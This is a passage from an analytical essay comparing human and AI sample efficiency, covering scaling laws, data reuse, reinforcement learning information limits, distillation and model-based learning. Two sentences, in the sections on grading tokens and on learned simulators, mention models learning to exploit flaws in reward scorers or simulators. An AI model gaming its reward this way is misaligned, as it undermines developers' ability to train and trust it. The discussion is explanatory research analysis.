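The essay that Byrnes answered corrects this estimate. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second through a million fibres. That is ten bits per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The essay counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see much the same thing. Twelve years of sight come to about 300 terabytes. The largest openly reported corpora have grown to 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes. Together, these changes reduce the ratio of visual data to text from 170 to about four. Text is easy to compress, so the essay also compares information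 content, which puts the text at about 20 terabytes and the ratio at 15.

So a child may receive more raw information than a language model. It is much less clear how much of that information is useful, because the estimate doesn't allow for repetition over long periods, such as seeing the same bedroom wall every morning. Patel puts a person's whole sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, well below a modern text corpus. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. If 300 terabytes are counted as 100 billion tokens, each token stands for about 24,000 bits, so whether a child receives more than a model depends on how much visual detail we think a learner needs.

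If people learned efficiently because they had abundant sensory data, losing most of it should do great damage, so people born blind are a better test than any choice of unit. Byrnes points out that they and deafblind people are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than the 200 million tokens he allows a hearing person.

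The strength of this argument depends on how much data the other senses supply. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision accounts for more than 99% of sensory input. If so, a child born blind would receive at most about three terabytes by the age of 12, less than the compressed text corpus. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would still receive far more data than the corpus contains. Neither estimate is based on measurements of those senses. Still, blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require sight, and the BabyLM entry that trained on images as well as text did no better with the images. Touching and moving things may teach a child most of what it needs to know about objects.

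### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours of practice. According to the essay, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have covered about ten billion using its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's total comes to 6.7 million hours, roughly 220,000 times a teenager's 30 hours, and Tesla's comes to 333 million hours, roughly 11 million times as long.

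The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours. If all of those hours count as preparation for driving, Waymo's ratio falls to about 70 and Tesla's to about 3,600. Patel estimates the remaining gap at three to four orders of magnitude or more. That fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's road mileage, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

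On these figures, prior experience shrinks the ratio by a factor of about 3,000. This is only a rough guide, partly because a system may not have needed every mile it drove in order to learn. A company that carries passengers in driverless cars also presumably needs them to drive better than someone who has just passed a driving test.

The size of the car's computer may also matter. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in a human brain. The essay suggests that a network this small needs more data to make up for its size. Both companies already train their software in learned simulations of traffic, so a lack of simulators can't explain the mileage.

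Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's entire training data is unfair, but argues that a fair comparison would still favour the teenager. He imagines a developer giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with all the videos and books it could use, and then 30 hours in a real car. No existing algorithm, he says, would then drive as well as a person. He thinks that if one could, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

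The essay's writer accepts that some ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's practice but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life.

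Byrnes points out that nobody has done this, but that is weaker evidence if such a model would be too large for a car, an explanation he rejects. His request for a demonstration is better justified. A teenager's past can explain those 30 hours only if we can also explain how the teenager turned 16 years of mostly unrelated experience into knowledge that helps with driving. A machine with a similar past would have to do the same before we could attribute the difference to experience alone.

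## Would larger models or more computation per example close the gap?

A car's computer limits the size of the network that drives it, and a small network may need more miles than a large one to drive equally well. Similarly, a larger language model usually learns more from each token. Perhaps models need so much data only because they are still much smaller than a brain. Developers can also do more work on each example, by repeating text, rewriting it or training several models on it. All of these methods use more computation to reduce the amount of data needed.

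### How much data can size replace?

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula to the final loss, which is the average penalty per token:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers estimated E and the constants A, B, α and β. The formula is called the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model the team built to test its findings.

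Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a 1% larger model gets about 1% less data. The change in size lowers the second term by α% and the change in data raises the third by β%. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

At this "compute-optimal" point, the size term is β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B / D^β. If N then grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to fill its place without raising the loss. The smaller data set D′ that gives the same loss satisfies

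B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β,

so the saving is

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original unrounded constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, an infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the saving to a factor of 7.1. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted the law to results on a different text collection, with α and β both set to 0.3527, and their constants also give a factor of 7.1.

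In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that making models larger reduces the data they need about tenfold. He considers people thousands to millions of times more efficient than current models, so he concludes that larger versions of these models can't match them. The tenfold figure is about right for a compute-optimal model, but many models are not compute-optimal.

### A small model has more to gain

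Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The compute-optimal ratio is around 20. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheap to run afterwards. For any starting point, the saving is

D / D′ = (1 + size term / data term)^(1/β).

With the corrected constants, Llama 3 8B has a size term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032, so an infinitely large model could save far more data than the original constants implied.

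| Constants | Saving from a compute-optimal start | Saving from Llama 3 8B | Tokens still needed to match Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 8.5 | 78 | 193 billion |
| Corrected | 7.1 | 166 | 90 billion |
| Fitted to other text | 7.1 | 160 | 94 billion |

Rounding the exponents to two decimal places, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in the body of their paper, lowers the result from 78 to 55. A result we want to rely on shouldn't depend that much on the third decimal place of β.

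Most of the 166-fold saving doesn't require an enormous model. On the corrected constants, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 645 billion tokens would match Llama 3 8B with 23 times less data and less than a fifth of the training computation. Making the model infinitely large would reduce the data only by another factor of seven. So part of the apparent gap between people and small models comes from a commercial decision to train small models on more data because they are cheaper to run. But even an infinitely large model would need 90 to 193 billion tokens, roughly 700 to 1,400 times what a 12-year-old has taken in.

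### Stretching the curve

These limits lie far outside the range of the experiments behind them. Llama 3's corpus is 30 times the size of the largest one in the runs to which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula. Letting N grow while D stays fixed also pushes the number of tokens per parameter towards zero, where the formula is known to fail. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar computation. They couldn't explain the higher losses.

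The additive form is also open to doubt. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse the further the predicted runs were, in computation, from the runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) compared the additive formula with a law in which size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the additive formula's errors were about three times the other law's when predicting bigger models and about twice the other law's when predicting bigger data sets, although the two laws had nearly equal errors at the farthest extrapolation. Patel's argument depends on size and data contributing separately, so an interaction could raise or lower his limit.

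*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and data, and so supports the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But we can infer little from this about a model with almost no tokens per parameter.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went some way in that direction by training larger and larger models on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a human adult. With standard training, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, learning quirks of its training text that made it worse at predicting new text. The Chinchilla formula can't reproduce this, because in it a larger N always lowers the loss.

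### Is the brain just bigger?

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly five trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a brain-sized model would be 20 times larger than today's. By the Chinchilla law, making a five-trillion-parameter model that much larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 2.5 with the original constants or 4.7 with the corrected ones. If the original model trained on 100 trillion tokens, it used 500,000 times as many as a human adult's 200 million, so size would account for very little of the gap. A synapse may be equivalent to thousands of parameters, but that wouldn't help much, since the formula limits the reduction in data even for a model with infinitely many parameters.

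This is a good argument against scaling up today's training methods, but a weaker one against the idea that a very large network could learn efficiently if developers trained it differently. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes that case in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He suggests that the brain has far more connections than it needs to fit its data and makes large changes in response to each example. Such a learner would perform poorly for a long time and forget most of what it saw, but would eventually find a solution that works well in new situations. He proposes testing this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

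A 12-year-old's brain has about 750,000 synapses for every token of language the child has taken in. The largest single model in the experiments by Kim and colleagues had seven parameters per token, so those results can't rule out the possibility that larger models would close the gap.

The evidence for Branwen's proposal is ambiguous, though. Children can recover remarkably well after surgeons remove half of the brain, which is consistent with the brain having a lot of spare capacity but also suggests that intelligence doesn't need all of it. Branwen rates his own proposal "unlikely". Byrnes finds it coherent but thinks it is wrong, partly because the cortex's circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

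### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to do more with a fixed corpus is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, but the benefit of further passes falls quickly. Repetition can therefore cut the unique text a model needs by a factor of nearly four. It doesn't reduce the total text the model reads, which is the fairer measure when comparing a model with a child who hears most sentences once.

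Kim and colleagues looked for ways to improve training on repeated data. Their baseline already used the best number of passes and the best model size they could find for 200 million tokens. They then strengthened weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero unless the data counteract it. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, larger models stopped overfitting, and the loss followed a smooth curve that levelled off at 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the baseline.

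They also tried ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. Ensembling may help because each model picks up different patterns, so together they use more of the information in the text than any one model does. Using both larger models and more models per ensemble lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

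The researchers calculated that the baseline would need 3.75 times as much text to reach the same loss as their best actual ensemble, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. To match the limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models, it would need 5.17 times as much. Running several models takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a single model on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. This model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the benefit.

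Kim and colleagues report a much larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, from further training on mathematics. Eight copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on four billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests. One copy trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. However, about half of the improvement over ordinary training on four billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data. The 73-billion-token run used neither, so with better settings it might have reached the same score with less data.

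### Writing new text from old

A model can also learn from rewritten versions of its corpus. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, first pair documents on similar subjects. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the later steps. The researchers take a model trained on the corpus and train it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first. It then produces new documents from those in the corpus, and a fresh model trains on both. Separate documents often express the same underlying idea, and this method uses that fact, while ordinary pretraining makes little use of it.

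The team trained models on up to a trillion tokens and compared them with models trained on repeated copies of the original text, using the same amount of computation. The synthetic documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much unique text. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, that is equivalent to having about six times as much unique text (20^0.6), rather than 12 times (60% of 20).

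*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that adding 32 rephrased versions of each web document was worth 1.48 times as much data. Joining the versions into one long document, or lengthening a document by inserting explanations of its reasoning, raised this to 1.80. The advantage of these longer documents over plain rephrasing grew with the amount of generated text, so 1.80 may not be the limit. But if the model that writes the new versions was trained on trillions of tokens, some of the saving comes from that training data.

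### Training on patterns before words

Some researchers start training with data that contain no language, hoping to give the model a useful prior. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random weights sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Each sequence of grids uses a different random network, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. The researchers discarded sequences that were too regular to teach much.

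They trained models on 164 million tokens of this material before training them on ordinary text. The models then reached a given loss 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner and finished with perplexity 4 to 6% lower. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.) The grids helped more than 1.6 billion extra tokens of natural text in the same early stage. Because the advantage held across several model sizes and throughout training, Lee and colleagues argued that it wasn't a fragile effect of the starting weights.

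The benefit of the grids may have depended on the model's starting weights. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and got a 5.4% improvement with the original starting weights. When the weights that represent tokens started from much smaller random values, both versions improved, but the model without the grids improved more and the gap closed. Grids added on top of the normal training still helped models that saw 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

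Stern and colleagues also compared the grids with language under the same computing budget. When only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating the text gave a lower loss than using the grids, nested brackets or any other synthetic material they tried. Models tended to forget the artificial patterns once language training began. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the models' language.

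In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or a simpler kind of cellular automaton, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. With the best of these, a model reached the baseline's loss using about 60% of the tokens, a 1.7-fold saving. The lower loss didn't reliably lead to better scores on language tests, and training on extra English text instead worked much better. At human amounts of language, training first on data with structure but no meaning seems to give a small head start and little beyond that.

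Progress also comes in small steps in contests that limit the amount of training text. In this year's BabyLM contest, Yang and colleagues condensed some of their text to fit more examples within the word limit. They then hid more of the nearby clues during training to make the model use information from further back. The second change added only 0.23 points to their leading score, and the eight best entries from other teams were within about 1.1 points of each other.

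### Adding up the savings

| Method | Reduction in unique text | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | nearly 4 | Saves no exposure |
| Strong weight decay, larger models and ensembles | 3.75 measured, 5.17 projected | Tested on up to 1.6 billion tokens |
| Megadocs | 1.8 | Hidden data in the model that rewrites the text |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | perhaps 6 | Rough conversion from test scores |
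| Music, grammars or cellular automata first | up to 1.7 | Fades with more text |

Multiplying some of these figures is reasonable. Kim and colleagues' gain comes on top of repetition, so the two together give about 4 × 5.17, or 21. The 5.17 already assumes infinitely large models, so the product shouldn't include another factor of seven for infinite size. If megadocs help just as much on top of this, the total rises to 37. Using bootstrapped documents instead of megadocs would give about 125. The benefits of the two methods probably overlap, because both restate what the corpus contains. Multiplying every row of the table gives about 370, which is almost certainly too generous.

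A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has had about 113,000 times as much language as a child entering adolescence. Dividing by 37 leaves a factor of about 3,000, and dividing by 370 leaves about 300. For an overtrained model like Llama 3 8B, choosing a better size first would save another factor of 23, and the more cautious total would then leave about 130. Measured in powers of ten, the known methods cover between a third and a half of the distance for a model that is already a sensible size. (Reinforcement learning has a further way of trading computation for data, practice inside a learned simulator, but that saves attempts at a task rather than text.)

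Trained on 200 million tokens, as much language as Patel allows an adult, the best ensemble did as well as standard training on 750 million. The projected limit is equivalent to standard training on about a billion tokens, and Llama 3's corpus of 15 trillion tokens is still 15,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the fivefold saving would hold for larger corpora, but their largest had 1.6 billion tokens, so applying it to 15 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of more than 9,000.

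## Why does reinforcement learning need so many attempts?

Models gain much of their skill at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem in this training, while a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice.

### One step of training

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It suits tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ. The checker gives each attempt a reward r, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

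advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that every token in an attempt becomes more probable in its position if the attempt's advantage was positive, and less probable if it was negative. A cap limits how much each update can change the model, and a small penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = −0.26. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the one success and slightly away from each failure.

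Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the successful attempt included a pointless detour, the detour becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem. These accidents average out only over many attempts. By contrast, a student who gets a wrong answer can look back and find the line where they dropped a minus sign.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all 16 succeed. *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by making extra attempts and discarding the problems on which the model always failed or always succeeded. Training then reaches the same performance sooner, but the discarded attempts still cost computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts a model needs before it has at least one success and one failure. If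 each attempt succeeds with probability p, it is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1,

or about 100 attempts at a 1% success rate.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a complete training run of 5.3 million attempts, made over 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. The model's score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run went through its questions 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 attempts. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question. Both figures are below Patel's hundreds to thousands, but they come from older models, and the leading companies rarely publish their own figures.

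Attempts also go out of date. According to the July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, training a language model on attempts by even a slightly older version of itself can be unstable. Language models therefore keep needing new attempts, whereas programs that learned Atari games could reuse old ones freely.

### At most one bit

Information theory gives a more general reason for all these attempts. The result of a pass/fail test carries, on average, at most

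H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where p is the chance of passing. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 0.5. At a 1% success rate it is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure is no surprise. Showing the model a correct answer to which it had given a 1% probability would supply 6.6 bits every time.

| Success rate | Chance that a group of 16 teaches nothing | Average attempts for a mixed result | Maximum bits per attempt |
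|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 3 | 1 |
| 6.25% (1 in 16) | 36% | 16 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 85% | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The figures for 99% and 99.9% success are the same as those for 1% and 0.1%. A model that already does a task well therefore learns little from each attempt, which is a problem if the job requires near-perfect reliability.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared these amounts with pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of that, and Ord estimates that text supplies about three bits per token for most of pretraining. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem runs to more than 10,000 tokens, so reinforcement learning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and pretraining supplies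 at least 30,000 times as much. A long software task might take a million tokens and still produce only one bit, which would raise the ratio to three million. A 1% success rate would make both ratios another 12 times larger.

Ord points out that these are upper limits, not measurements of what a model actually learns. Partial credit could supply more than one bit, and a lot of internet text isn't worth learning. He guesses that reinforcement learning produces great depth in a narrow area but little breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at the games they practised, but practising one Atari game usually made it harder for a program to learn another.

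### Why a few bits can be enough

The July essay responds to Ord's argument and a similar one from Patel. It starts by noting that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, which seems hard to reconcile with their arguments. At DeepSeek's batch size, ten steps means 5,120 attempts, which provide at most 5,120 bits about which answers were right. The essay argues that this is enough because all of those bits concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. A few thousand bits can also select among a huge number of behaviours that the model has already learned, much as ten bits picked out the winning rule in the card game.

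As evidence, the essay notes that models improve less by imitating their own successful attempts than through reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives them a target at every token. DeepSeekMath found the same. But this evidence is weaker than it appears, since the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which attempts passed. Both methods use that information, and GRPO also uses the failures.

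According to the essay, a shortage of bits does limit what reinforcement learning can teach. The method can't teach a model language from scratch, and it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Developers therefore first train the model on examples similar to the task, a stage called mid-training. The whole DeepSeek run supplied less than a megabyte of information about right and wrong answers. At three bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train its base model supplied about 5.5 terabytes.

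DeepSeekMath's results fit this account. Reinforcement learning made the most common answer among several attempts more likely to be right, but it didn't increase the chance that at least one of them was right. The model seems to have become better at choosing answers it could already produce. It had seven billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the same may not be true of every later system.

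Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning computation to match the gain from 100 times more inference computation. In an online version, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he estimates that an improvement comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times more. He links this to the low information per token, but that can be only part of the explanation. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative, its curve of performance against the logarithm of computation would shift sideways without changing slope. For the slope to be shallower, the handicap has to grow during training, which may happen to some extent because attempts lengthen as models learn to reason for longer. Epoch AI's *How Persistent Is the Inference Cost Burden* disputes Ord's pessimistic forecast on different grounds,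 arguing that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

### Grading every token

Developers can get more information from each attempt by scoring its individual steps. DeepSeekMath did better with rewards for each reasoning step than with one reward at the end. However, scoring steps usually requires a second model. DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided such scorers for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit the scorers' mistakes.

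On-policy distillation uses a stronger model as a teacher. The student model writes an attempt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token. Each token then gets a penalty of

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability),

so training discourages tokens that the student finds more plausible than the teacher does. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the company's researchers compare ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess and finding out only who won. Copying a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster in positions a beginner would never reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach mark each of your own moves.

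In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was wrong but got no penalty, because it followed from the reasoning before it.

On-policy distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Qwen3's developers reported a score of 67.6% on AIME after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, but 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines used distillation to raise a similar model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% by copying a teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

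These comparisons leave out the training the teacher needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the student no longer needs successes of its own but needs a competent teacher. The method therefore reduces the training needed to learn a skill only for the second model. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using pass/fail rewards for models that can discover better behaviour, then using a teacher to pass that behaviour on to a smaller model.

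A reward for every token should supply thousands of times more information than one reward per attempt, but the measured saving is closer to tenfold, partly because the rewards overlap. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a student model on 64 fixed attempts at one maths problem, using the teacher's grades for only the first part of each attempt. Using grades beyond the first 1,024 tokens brought little further improvement, even up to 7,168 tokens.

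The later tokens also taught the student something. Yao and colleagues divided attempts into blocks of 1,024 tokens and trained the student on one block at a time. Training on any one block reduced the student's disagreement with the teacher on the other blocks by 46.5% to 70.4%, so the blocks shared much of what they taught. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) found that grading 0.1% to 1% of the tokens could match or beat grading all of them in some settings.

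### Practising in a learned world

People can also avoid some attempts by imagining them. Someone moving a wardrobe can picture it jamming in the doorway before lifting it. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program can do something similar using a learned model of the world. GRPO has no separate model of this kind, so the language model has to write out every attempt and have it checked.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict what will happen in a game after each action. Before it moves, it samples a few possible actions, simulates their consequences and runs most of its remaining simulations on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old games with its latest model, so it can learn more from them.

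The Atari 100k benchmark allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference score is 1, EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games, but its results varied widely.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
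| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

A few very large wins raise the mean. The program did best in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. It did badly in games with large mazes or long waits between rewards, where people's existing ideas about objects and goals probably help them most. In nine of the 26 games, no deep reinforcement learning program in the published comparison reached the human score.

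Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, trained for Minecraft without playing the actual game. It first learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' keystrokes and mouse movements. It then practised inside the simulator, using labelled events in the recordings to learn what to reward. It was the first program to learn from recorded data alone how to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions. It did much better than earlier programs that imitated players and used 100 times as much data.

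The simulator learned most of its ability to predict the effects of actions with keystrokes and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. But Dreamer 4 needed fewer attempts of its own because it learned from a great many made by people. Playing for 2,500 hours would take a person 156 days at 16 hours a day.

### Do imagined attempts count?

If we count only time spent playing the real game, EfficientZero V2 learns from about two hours of experience and Dreamer 4 from none of its own. Byrnes objects to this way of counting. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learned. He adds that a person playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything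 else, so imagined practice takes the place of other experience.

Whether to count imagined attempts as well as real ones depends on the purpose. For a robot that might break something, the real attempts matter because imagined mistakes do almost no harm. To compare how well a person and a program learn, we should count both, or the program will seem to learn efficiently when it has mostly done more computation. People might also run many fast simulations unconsciously, which would raise the human count. Byrnes finds this implausible, but nobody has a count that would settle the question.

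### From games to language

Model-based methods are harder to apply to the tasks that people give language models. There is often little reason to use them for programming and mathematics, because running a program's tests takes less computation and is more accurate than using a large network to predict the result. A learned simulator would help more where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in a negotiation or a laboratory experiment, but its predictions are also hardest to check there. A model could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, just as it can exploit a flawed scorer.

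Language models learn a lot about how the world works from pretraining, but this knowledge is mixed up with whatever determines the model's next word, so developers can't easily run it as a separate simulator. Reasoning in words before answering may provide some of the benefit of a simulator, since a model can describe what would happen if it took a certain step. Language may even have an advantage over most learned simulators, which predict one small action at a time. People plan in large chunks, such as "fly to Boston", without imagining every movement, and a sentence can describe a chunk that lasts a second or a year.

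As of mid-2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a learned simulator broad enough to train a language model across the range of work it does, but developers had used narrower simulations, mostly of people. Google trained its medical system AMIE in simulated consultations, and Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model partly on conversations with invented users who needed it to operate software tools. Learned reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, also let developers train a model without a person judging every attempt. Waymo recently developed a much richer simulator from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates camera and laser readings for its cars, but it simulates only driving.

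## Can an inefficient learner still learn quickly by the clock?

A learner that needs a huge number of attempts can still finish early if each attempt is short or if many of them happen at once. Let n be, as before, the number of examples it needs, τ the time each example takes, and p the number it can gather in parallel. The time it needs by the clock is then

t = nτ / p.

Sample efficiency affects only n, the number of examples needed. Suppose a person reaches a given skill level after 100 examples, taken one after another at an hour each, for a total of 100 hours. A machine that is 10,000 times less sample-efficient needs a million examples, also an hour each. With 100,000 parallel streams, it finishes in 10 hours, a tenth of the person's time. With 10 streams, it takes 100,000 hours, which is a thousand times as long as the person took and more than 11 years of continuous running.

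The formula overestimates how fast a system can learn when p is very large, because a learner has to absorb some examples before it can make good use of the next ones. If training needs at least 1,000 rounds, each building on the last, it can't take less than 1,000τ, however much hardware the developer buys. That minimum is about a week if each attempt lasts ten minutes, and about 19 years if each attempt is a week-long experiment.

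### Nine hours of chess

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi starting with random weights and the rules. Before every move, it ran 800 simulations, using its network to choose which sequences of moves to explore (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Training then adjusted the network to give more weight to the moves this search had favoured and to predict the winner more accurately.

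| Game | Games played in training | Training time | Time to overtake a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none.

A person playing hour-long games for 16 hours a day would need about 7,500 years to play 44 million of them. AlphaZero gained on both τ and p. It spent 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 100 moves, counting both sides, took four seconds, or 1/900 of an hour. Playing one game at a time, it would still have needed more than five years to play 44 million. To finish in nine hours, it had to play about 5,400 games at once. The 100 moves are my rough guess at a typical game, but the result is close to the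 number of chips that generated the games, which was 5,000.

### Forty-four days of StarCraft

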